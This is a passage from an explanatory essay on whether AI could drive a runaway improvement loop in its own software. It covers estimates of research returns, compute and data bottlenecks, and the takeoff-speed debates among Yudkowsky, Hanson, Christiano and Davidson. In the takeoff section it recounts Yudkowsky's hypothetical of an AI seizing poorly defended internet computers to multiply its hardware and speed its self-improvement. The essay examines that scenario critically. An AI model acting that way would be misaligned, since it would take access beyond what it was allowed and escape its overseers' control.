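4. Ten doublings take 6 × (1 − 0.794¹⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.794) months, which is about 26.

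The same steps give the other columns of the table.

| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.67 | 1 | 1.43 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 79% | 100% | 135% |
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5th doubling | 2.4 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| 10th doubling | 3 weeks | 6 months | 7 years |
| All ten | 26 months | 5 years | 27 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.5, the equation, like Solomonoff's, then reaches infinity within three months.

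The value of r determines whether the loop speeds up, but λ affects how sharply it does. If r is still 1.5 and λ is only 0.5, ten doublings take 38 months instead of 26.

A fading loop can also be fast at first. Full automation could bring a sudden jump in the number of researchers, so Forethought considers a first doubling that takes only a month. At r = 0.7, progress then slows steadily, and the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software still becomes 32 times as efficient in about ten months. At one doubling every six months, the same gain would take two and a half years.

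### Estimating r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research input has grown. In Forethought's roughest estimate, the median algorithm across all kinds of problems became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Efficiency therefore doubled about four times for each doubling of the workforce, which makes r about 4, though Forethought puts little trust in this figure.

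In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) did this more carefully for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used counts of published papers as a proxy for research input, and fitted Jones's equation to these counts and existing estimates of how quickly each field's software had improved. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9.

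The table compares two of these values with Forethought's estimate and with earlier estimates by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced new ways of estimating r.

| Kind of software | Central r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs (Epoch AI) | 0.8 | – |
| Linear programming, used in planning and scheduling (Epoch AI) | 1.1 | – |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
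| Computer vision (Epoch AI) | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data (Epoch AI) | 1.6 | – |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic problems (Epoch AI) | 3.5 | – |
| Algorithms of all kinds (Forethought) | 4 | – |

Ho and Whitfill's range for reinforcement learning is even wider, from 0.4 to 2.7. The range for language models, the most relevant kind of software here, is entirely above 1.

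But these ranges leave out some of the uncertainty about the data. A count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer relies on residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision. If research in the wider field grew more slowly than the papers Ho and Whitfill counted, the true r is higher than their estimate. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

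They then measured research input using OpenAI's staff, which grew about 2.3-fold a year from late 2022 onwards, and its spending on compute, which grew about 3.7-fold a year. With compute weighted by its share of research spending, roughly two-thirds, research input grew 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency grew about threefold, so r is just under 1. Both measures of research input are reasonable, but they put language models on opposite sides of the threshold.

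Forethought reasons that improvements made after the main training run, such as better fine-tuning, could as much as double the measured r, and that entirely new abilities could double it again. This raises its best guess to between 1 and 4, which it then lowers to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. These factors are worth allowing for, but the adjustments are as large as most of the differences between the estimates, and nobody has measured them directly.

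### A tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed at the levels Ho and Whitfill found and nothing else got in the way. They average the results for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by 31%, so a tenfold increase takes about 8.5 doublings. The first takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. The total is about 17 months.

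The λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the research staff makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped each other more than they duplicated each other's work. Ord describes models in which λ can't exceed 1. If we set it to 1 and keep the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes a similar time, about 23 months. But the software would have to become almost 4,000 times as efficient along the way, compared with about 360 times in Chan and colleagues' version, so the estimate of r would have to hold over much more progress. At r = 1.2, the low end of the central values, it would have to hold for a millionfold gain, and the speed-up would take about three years.

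### More tasks or cheaper tasks

Jones's equation treats all researchers as interchangeable, although many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. The usual calculation of r also assumes full automation, while AI and people currently share the work.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Better software can raise the share of tasks that AI can do, which he calls capability, or the amount of work that AI does on those tasks with the same compute, which he calls efficiency. An AI that does a task better also counts as more efficient, because he treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task.

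If AI can do only half of a company's research tasks, making it cheaper to run soon stops helping, because the AI copies finish their half and have to wait for people to do the rest. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another, even unlimited copies would raise the company's output to only about six times what its human staff could produce alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times.

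Now suppose AI learns to do almost every task but costs as much to run as before. The chips still run the equivalent of 9,000 researchers, spread over more kinds of work. The company can never have more than the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, and ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth slows.

The loop therefore has to meet a condition for each channel:

- **Efficiency returns above 1.** When total research input doubles, the efficiency of AI on tasks it can already do must more than double.
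- **Capability returns above 1.** When total research input doubles, the limit set by the human-only tasks must also more than double.

Progress in efficiency can't make up for a shortfall in capability, or vice versa. The efficiency condition is the familiar r applied to the cost of running AI, and the capability condition is an additional requirement. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some of the tasks, but the loop can still speed up indefinitely if their share shrinks fast enough. Researchers can therefore look for these conditions in current data, while people still do part of the research.

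### How close the two conditions are

Tadepalli estimates that AI does about 2.5 times as much work per unit of compute each year, while the research staff at leading companies grows 2.4-fold. Efficiency therefore doubles about 1.33 times a year and staff about 1.24 times, and the ratio of the two gives returns of 1.07.

For capability, he starts from METR's finding that the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. He then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. By that estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. Together these figures give capability returns of 3.45.

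The figure of 60% rests on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. If he includes tasks longer than one hour, it falls to about 30%, but the capability returns would then be about 1.4, so the condition would still hold. A more serious worry is that METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks, so a longer time horizon may automate less of a researcher's job than the calculation implies.

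Efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold, but the evidence for them is worse. Tadepalli averages four estimates of the efficiency gain. The highest, 3.2-fold a year, is based on falling prices for open models. The lowest, only about 9% a year, is limited to improvements that work equally well at any scale. Using the highest estimate alone would give efficiency returns of about 1.4, and using the lowest alone would give 0.1.

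To allow for this uncertainty, he ran 200,000 simulations, each with a different set of plausible inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, and in another 37% capability was growing fast enough but efficiency was not. He cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. That figure depends on the ranges he chose and how he weighted the four estimates.

Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress met both conditions, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. On this model, a good measurement of how quickly the resources needed to run a fixed piece of research fall would be better evidence about the loop than another record on a test of new abilities.

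Both conditions concern the long run. Progress could speed up for a while as AI takes over more tasks, even if one condition fails and the loop later fades.

### Whether past returns will last

All these estimates come from years when people did the research and compute was growing rapidly. If some discoveries required larger computers, then some of the gains attributed to labour came partly from hardware. Chan and colleagues expect this to make r look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips.

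Some evidence suggests that the effect is large. Tadepalli reports that Hans Gundlach and colleagues traced a 6,930-fold gain in the efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023. All but about 2.6-fold of it came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, finds that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and check. A company with a fixed stock of chips would keep its existing benefits but couldn't find more by moving to a larger scale.

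Economists also developed Jones's equation for an economy in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but an automated company might multiply its research labour by thousands. The equation has no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. Ho and Whitfill mention an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell with such a limit, but it is harder to fit to data.

The equation predicts infinite efficiency by a fixed date because of its particular form. Ord shows that growth can keep speeding up without any such date. Roughly, this happens if each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. If the first doubling took six months, the next ones would take 3 months, 2 months, 1.5 months and so on. The total time has no upper limit, so the software never becomes infinitely efficient. But ten doublings would take under 18 months, less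 than in the r = 1.5 column above, so proving that efficiency never becomes infinite would not rule out very rapid growth in the next few years.

Ord calls the process in these models a "labour explosion" because it increases the number of cheap researchers, not their intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter and would presumably do so when that was a better use of effort. This could make the real loop stronger than the estimates of r suggest. But intelligence may improve much more slowly than efficiency for the same research effort, and Ho and Whitfill leave open which effect is larger.

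### Approaching the limits

r must eventually fall, however high it starts, because there is a limit to what software can do on a fixed set of chips. At that limit r is zero, because more research produces no further gain. How long any speedup lasts depends on how far away the limit is and how gradually r falls on the way.

Suppose r starts at 1.5, as in the table, but drops by 0.1 with every doubling. The doublings get shorter until r reaches 1, then longer again. Progress peaks at about 2.2 times its starting speed. Ten doublings take 38 months, which is quicker than the five years at r = 1 but far from a runaway. r reaches zero after 15 doublings, when the software is about 33,000 times as efficient as it was at the start.

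Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes much more room, from a millionfold to a 10¹⁶-fold gain in efficiency after full automation. Forethought argues that the limit is unlikely to lie just above human level, because people were only the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and because the first fully automated researchers will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses by adulthood. The brain comparison suggests that large savings are possible, but not how hard they are to find. If r falls below 1 early on, the loop would take a very long time to reach a millionfold gain, even if that gain is possible.

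### When labour isn't enough

Researchers also need compute for experiments, which the discussion so far has left out. In a software-only explosion, compute wouldn't grow along with the number of researchers. As a simple adjustment, Ho and Whitfill assume that compute makes up about two-thirds of research input, in line with its share of spending. If labour grows while compute doesn't, only the remaining third of the input grows.

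This divides r by three. The central estimate falls from 1.9 to 0.6 for language models and from 1.3 to 0.4 for computer vision, and all of the estimates end up below 1. Tadepalli's calculation doesn't include experiments, so it can't rule this out.

Dividing by three may be too large or too small a correction. Companies chose today's mix of people and chips when skilled researchers were scarce. With millions of automated researchers and the same chips, they could put far more thought into each experiment, choose better ones and stop failures sooner. But if a new idea has to pass a full-scale test before anyone can rely on it, the extra thought can only eliminate unnecessary tests.

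## What could hold the loop back?

An AI company with a thousand times its present research labour and no extra chips would have far more ideas than it could test. How much faster it improved its software would depend on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with a production function, an equation for the output that a given mix of inputs yields. Here the inputs are experiment compute, *K*, and research labour, *L*, and the output is useful research effort, *F*:

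F = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The halves give the two inputs equal weight. The important number is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one soon stops helping without more of the other, just as a bakery with too few ovens gains little from hiring more bakers.

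In the table, compute stays at 1 while labour grows from a starting value of 1.

| σ | *F* with 10 times the labour | *F* with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (substitutes) | 4.6 | 330 |
| 1 (borderline) | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 |

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the equation becomes F = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L). Ten times the labour gives 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even with unlimited labour, the compute term keeps the denominator from falling below 0.5, so *F* can never exceed 2.

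Whitfill and Wu work out what this means for a software-only explosion in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If compute and labour are substitutes, the loop speeds up whenever r is above 1. In the borderline case between substitutes and complements, r times labour's share of the input has to be above 1, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided r by three. If compute and labour are complements, research effort hits a ceiling, and the loop speeds up only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. But then a fixed staff of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

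### How large an experiment has to be

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how much compute AI companies bought as chips became much cheaper relative to researchers. The more easily a company can replace thinking with computing, the more it will increase its compute per researcher in response. They collected 27 company-years of figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute per employee rose steeply as the relative price of compute fell, which gave a σ of 2.58.

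This treats every unit of experiment compute as equally useful, whatever the size of the company's main models. But an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If a useful test has to be a tenth the size of the largest training run, a company that makes its largest run ten times bigger needs ten times the compute for each test. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version that uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford as the input. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. Companies still shifted their spending towards compute, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace the experiments. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments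 are perfect complements.

Better algorithms don't solve the problem in the second version. They reduce the compute needed for a given experiment, but they also increase the effective compute of the company's next model, so the experiments have to grow with it. A company that could run only five near-frontier tests at a time before the algorithms improved can still run only five afterward.

The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used for research each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction wouldn't matter if it were the same factor every year. But the assumption also fixes the number of frontier experiments, which the second version is meant to capture, so the estimate of −0.10 depends only on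 how staff numbers moved with prices and training compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Whitfill and Wu had assumed a ratio of experiments to training of one to three, rather than nine to one, though the two sources may define research and training differently.

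A company could measure σ by giving its teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper method is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Getting more from the same chips

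If labour and compute are complements, more researchers won't help much, but better ones might, because a good researcher learns more from each experiment. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. Whitfill and Wu account for this in their model. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a company can run a thousand times as many. Their result holds as long as that fraction stays fixed, but AI systems that kept getting better at extrapolating from small tests would keep raising the number of useful tests.

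A newer benchmark, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), measures how much compute good experiment design saves. The model being tested proposes experiments on one of eight AI research problems and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. The highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached the same result in less than half the chip time. The figure for GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03. Since December 2025, the figure for the best models has doubled about every three months.

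In the production function, multiplying efficiency by 2.3 has the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.3. When σ is 0.5, either change raises the ceiling on research effort from 2 to 4.6. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, the ceiling would rise 16-fold in a year, even with no new chips.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would carry over to a leading company's research. The problems fit on one chip, scoring usually takes under ten minutes, and the model can always check how well it is doing. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, though with so few problems that could be chance. The best result a model reaches in its 40 hours has also improved much more slowly, doubling only every 14.6 months. Models have become much quicker at matching an expert, but that doesn't show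 they can make discoveries the expert would have missed.

The researchers also tested whether more thinking can replace compute by making Claude Opus 5.0 keep working on its plans while it waited for experiments to finish. It used compute 1.38 times as efficiently but cost 53% more to run, and the interval for the efficiency estimate was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. AI systems could also skip many experiments if they could predict the results. Given a description of an experiment and the results of earlier ones, the best models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the error that randomness makes unavoidable.

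Compute may not be the main limit for current research agents. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which an agent repeated its projects on much more powerful chips. An automated reviewer's average score for its papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the suggested explanation is that the agent designed its experiments badly. This is weak evidence about a human-level system, which would design experiments well enough for a shortage of chips to hold it back.

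A fixed stock of chips would also limit the gains from algorithms that work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that so many past discoveries were of this kind because companies were buying more compute every year and had little reason to look for methods that worked well without more compute. With a fixed stock of chips, companies would look harder for such methods, though nobody knows how many there are to find.

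### Data that a computer can check

Training requires data as well as compute. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028, internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Hiring people to write more examples may not help for long, since it is hard to demonstrate a task to a model that already does it better than you.

In mathematics and programming, companies get around this by training models on their own successful attempts. This works because checking an answer is usually much easier than finding it. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time. If it tries each problem 100 times, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one correct answer, and a perfect checker discards the wrong ones. The next model can then learn from many correct solutions that no person had to write.

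Now suppose the checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in ten. Of 100 attempts, it keeps the five good ones and about ten bad ones, so two-thirds of the training data is wrong. This is a serious problem in fields such as law or management, where even experts disagree about what counts as a good answer. In other fields the check is reliable but slow. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which have taken decades because developers can't crash cars a million times to learn from the results. Testing a treatment for ageing might take 60 years.

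AI research seems to be closer to chess. An agent can change training code, run it, and see whether the model improves. But Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Transformer that much of what AI researchers know exists only in their heads, or depends on studies that nobody has done yet. He also expects this problem in chip-making. Even if every employee of TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, wore a camera and explained their work aloud, he thinks companies would need months of recordings, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says his work depends on a small number of human experts, and that rushing it produces "slop".

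Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that an AI capable of research would look for ways to learn from less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice that self-driving cars have needed. That is a good argument that a better method exists, but AI researchers have always known that humans can learn from much less data, and they haven't found the method yet.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises a different possibility, that systems trained mainly on human work may be unable to get beyond human concepts, a limit it calls the "Abstraction Barrier". AlphaZero learned without human games and still played better than any person, so the barrier doesn't apply where a program can generate its own experience. Whether it applies to subjects without the clear rules of a game is an open question.

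The loop needs only the data that helps with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Progress on narrow capabilities could speed up while a lack of data held back the broad ones. A company might then have a system that was superhuman at designing training algorithms, while the models it helped train were still mediocre at running a factory.

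### The last 5%

Suppose AI can do 95% of the work in a research project and people have to do the other 5%. If a project takes 100 hours of work, then:

- AI that works ten times as fast as people finishes its part in 9.5 hours, and people add 5. The project takes 14.5 hours, so it is 6.9 times as fast.
- AI that works 100 times as fast finishes in just under an hour, and the project is 17 times as fast.
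- AI that works instantly leaves the 5 human hours, so the project is 20 times as fast.

However good the AI becomes at its part of the work, research cannot go more than 20 times as fast until AI takes over some of the rest.

This assumes that every project needs the full 5 hours of human work. If a company could make up for a little less human judgement by doing much more of everything else, the limit would be higher. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can make up for another, the same 5% would limit the speed-up to about 2,200 times. So we can infer little from the size of the remaining human share until we know how badly research suffers without it.

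The limit could also be lower than 20. Reaching 20 requires the whole staff to move to the remaining human tasks, but only senior people may be able to do these. If a fifth of the staff are qualified, and they already spend a quarter of their time on such tasks, they can do only four times as much of this work.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within the software. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45%, and eliminating it cuts the total by only 50%. Progress would look impressive for a while and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. They expect the largest gains in work that is easy to check, such as making trained models cheaper to run.

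The reply is that the human share won't stay at 5%. When it falls to 2.5%, the limit rises from 20 to 40, and at 1% it is 100. Whether this produces an explosion depends on how quickly the share falls. If it halves every year, the limit doubles every year, which is fast but steady. If the first halving takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the limit rises without bound in two years.

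In a mathematical study reported by Chan and colleagues, Davidson and three economists, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, found that automation can in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks, if it advances fast enough in both software and hardware research. A remaining human task therefore need not stop the loop. The result doesn't show whether automation will advance that fast, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow progress. Because the result includes hardware research, it also isn't evidence that software alone would be enough.

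### Waiting for training runs

Even a company with perfect researchers has to wait for its models to train. If each new model takes three months, the company can train only four a year. If each is twice as efficient as the last, efficiency grows 16-fold a year. More or faster researchers can raise that rate only by making each model a larger improvement on the last.

Developers could avoid long training runs by training for less time. A one-month run on the same chips uses a third of the compute of a three-month run. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the shorter run gives up a year's worth of algorithmic progress to save two months, which is too much to lose. But if research were going ten times as fast, a year's worth of progress would take only about five weeks, and the shorter run would be worthwhile. So long training runs should hold back the early part of an acceleration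 more than the later part, as long as shorter runs can produce models that are good enough.

A company can also keep improving one model through post-training, better tools and better instructions, which takes much less time than a new training run. Amazon's agents and ToolACE-DEV both improved existing models this way, but the gains shrank in later rounds. Chan and colleagues list both workarounds and say it is unclear how far they can go.

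### The sceptics' case

The software engineer Steve Newman argued in 2023 that an AI explosion might never happen. He accepted that AI would help improve AI, but thought that a feedback loop can just as well fade, and that limited training data and compute would hold it back as research labour became plentiful. He also expected progress to get harder near human level, because examples written by people would become less useful. He thought there might be a deeper limit on intelligence too, much as rockets can only just reach orbit from Earth and might never have managed it from a somewhat larger planet.

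Newman's point about human examples is now somewhat weaker in subjects where computers can check the answers, because models there learn from their own attempts. It is also harder to argue that delays and inefficiencies will cancel out the benefits of AI assistance, since Salvaggio reports that METR has estimated that this assistance explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But one acceleration doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, and nobody has refuted Newman's main claim, which was only that an explosion is not inevitable. The deeper limit on intelligence also remains possible, although there is no particular reason to expect it just above the human level.

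In Live Science, the computer scientist Peter Bentley raises hardware and real-world testing as obstacles. Today's chips could probably run millions of AI researchers, so the hardware objection is weak if it means there are too few chips to run them. It is much stronger if it means there are too few chips for their experiments. AI companies will keep buying chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. But if labour and compute are complements, research can't grow much faster than that stock, whose growth depends on factories, electricity and public consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Real-world testing is less of an obstacle for a new training algorithm, which a company can test in its own data centre, than for a robot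 or a medicine.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objects to language models themselves. One of his arguments, which progress has since weakened, is that they write one token at a time, so their mistakes accumulate. If every token has a 1% chance of ruining the answer, an answer of 100 tokens succeeds 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens almost never does. But models have become much better at noticing and correcting their mistakes, and the best ones complete research tasks that take experts hours or days. Such a task can take 500,000 tokens. A model that couldn't recover from errors would need to average no more than about one fatal error per 700,000 tokens to succeed even half the time.

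LeCun's other main argument is that text teaches a model too little about the physical world, and that people and animals learn far more efficiently. This has held up better, as the comparison between teenagers and self-driving cars suggests. But even if he is right that language models can't reach human level in every field, they might be good enough at AI research to discover the kind of system that can. Reed doubts this because he thinks automated researchers will be worst at finding new paradigms. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with an entirely new component, though the human experts, with the same 40 hours of compute, didn't invent anything either.

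## How fast could the transition run?

Forecasts of the time from human-level to far superhuman AI range from a few hours to many years. Most forecasters agree that AI will help to improve AI. They disagree about how long each round of improvement will take, how much it will add, and whether weaker systems will have changed the world before this process starts.

### Hours to weeks

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the fastest version, which they called "going FOOM", on their shared blog. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's expectation of a jump "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The AI would become far more intelligent than anything else and could soon make advances that would take people decades.

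In *Whence Your Abstractions?* and the posts that followed it, Yudkowsky reasoned from the history of improvement on Earth. Natural selection produced cats and people, but the selection process hardly changed. Human brains then produced science, but a modern scientist's brain has the same basic structure as an early farmer's. In both cases the products got better while the system that produced them stayed nearly the same. An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would also be improving the system that makes the improvements.

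Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares AI self-improvement to investing in bonds. A bond that pays a fixed sum gives steady growth, y = m·t. If you use the payments to buy more bonds, growth is proportional to the amount you already have, dy/dt = m·y, and is therefore exponential. Yudkowsky expected an AI that reinvested its improvements either to stall quickly or to improve very rapidly. Only a narrow range of returns, which he called a keyhole, would produce a transition slow enough for people to follow.

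One reader objected that *m* can take any value in that equation, so nothing in it makes a slow exponential unlikely. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out six months when he admitted that he couldn't predict the path mathematically. He replied that you can estimate the size of a keyhole without knowing where something will fly, and that human timescales are a tiny part of the possible range. His argument treats every speed as equally plausible, but the loop starts with human researchers, human-built chips and training runs that last months, so there is a reason to expect it to begin near human speeds.

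Yudkowsky also expected sudden jumps. His example is an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it has planned. It takes over poorly defended computers on the internet and gets 10,000 times as much hardware. Even if the extra hardware only speeds up its self-improvement ten times, the work takes five years instead of fifty, and each later improvement runs on far more machines.

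That example fits a clever program on a small computer better than it fits a leading AI company. At the end of 2025, renting every other AI chip in the world would have multiplied OpenAI's computing power by only seven to ten. If 10,000 times the hardware makes improvement ten times as fast, and the relationship follows a power law, then ten times the hardware makes it only 1.8 times as fast.

### Hanson's reply

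Hanson accepted that a better design could make an AI grow faster. He found the growth rate in Yudkowsky's picture hardest to believe. Ability would double in perhaps an hour, and nothing in economic history had grown nearly that fast. He also doubted that anyone would soon find a design that made so much difference, or that one measure of "smarts" could summarise what different AIs can do.

His own view was that progress comes from many small contributions across a whole economy. Each project borrows most of what it needs from others, so it's hard for one to get far ahead alone. He found support in Lenat's conclusion from Eurisko that AI programs learn slowly because they know so little. Lenat went on to build Cyc, an enormous store of common-sense facts entered by hand. If this sort of knowledge is the bottleneck, rewriting the program won't help much.

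Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a random symbol to see what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well, but he thought Cyc would keep only a little logic and perhaps the ability to count.

Neither of them gave a very good description of systems built by large-scale training. Yudkowsky was right that a general method of learning would beat facts entered by hand, and AI systems have become good at writing code. But a language model's abilities are stored in billions of learned numbers, which nobody can yet rewrite the way a programmer rewrites code. One of his readers warned in 2008 that an AI might find its own learned connections too complicated to reorganise. A model can rewrite the program that trains its successor, but training the successor takes weeks or months. It can edit the tools and instructions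 around itself in minutes, but the systems that have done this kept the same underlying model and made limited gains.

Hanson was right that an AI would need vast knowledge from other people, since language models learn from the writing of millions. But once a model is trained, one company can run as many copies as its chips allow, which makes a local lead easier to get than he expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, the technology on which Hanson based his own forecasts.

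### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano revived some of Hanson's arguments in a 2018 post, *Takeoff speeds*. He expected a "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, according to the definition quoted in a discussion of *Heretical Thoughts on AI*. Output should also double in eight years before it doubles in two.

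Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be the fastest economic change in history. At its current growth rate of about 3% a year, the world economy takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in eight years requires growth of 9% a year, and doubling in four requires 19%. A slow takeoff would, however, give people several years of obvious upheaval before the most extreme changes.

Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that can transform everything, someone will build a slightly worse one that is still extremely useful. Companies would put it to work, so growth would rise early. Yudkowsky expected a threshold instead. In *Hard Takeoff* he noted that chimpanzees have much the same brain anatomy as humans but never developed technology, so a few final changes may have made an enormous difference. He called this only a light suggestion, since five million years allows time for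 many small changes. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas AI developers try to make every model useful.

The last few years look more like Christiano's picture, because AI systems became useful programmers well before they reached human level overall. But this doesn't rule out a threshold at a higher level of ability, and Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

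His definition also depends on how quickly the economy responds. Suppose a company's AI goes from human level to far beyond it in six months. If factories and offices adopt it at once, output might double in a year without an earlier four-year doubling, and the takeoff counts as fast. If regulators and construction delays hold adoption back, output might take four years to double, and the same advance in AI counts as slow.

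### From a fifth of the work to all of it

To avoid this problem, Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy measures what AI could do if people deployed it wherever it paid. His clock starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. This would add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output. It stops when AI could automate all of them. The estimate builds up in stages:

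1. Davidson's best guess is that an AI able to do all the tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as one able to do 20%. He considers anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.
2. If people buy more chips and improve the chips and software without help from AI, effective compute grows about threefold a year, and the gap takes 8 years to cross.
3. A more careful model of human investment, with more of its bottlenecks, gives 12 years.
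4. When AI takes over part of the research along the way, the 12 years fall to 5.
5. Allowing all the inputs to vary gives a median of about 3 years, with a 10% chance of less than 10 months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years.

The median in the last step is lower than the best-guess run partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. Some combinations are also impossible. For example, if human-level AI needs only 1,000 times today's compute, the gap can't be 10,000-fold.

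Davidson's model covers progress up to human-level AI. He spent the least time on the part of his forecast that bears most directly on the bootstrap argument, the step from there to superintelligence. In a side remark, he says this step would probably take less than a year. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and human-level AI would multiply research effort more than tenfold. If ten times the effort meant ten times the progress, software efficiency would double ten times in a year, a roughly thousandfold gain.

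The model assumes that abilities improve smoothly as effective compute grows, so it can't produce Yudkowsky's threshold. It also leaves out shortages of data and delays in deployment. Davidson allowed for some of this by judgement in his own estimate. His median stayed at three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years.

### Three years of progress in one

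Forethought's simulation, published in August 2025, starts about where Davidson's main model stops. At the start, AI has just taken over all research at an AI company, and 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as the person it replaces but thinks 30 times as fast. The number of chips then stays fixed, and nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe.

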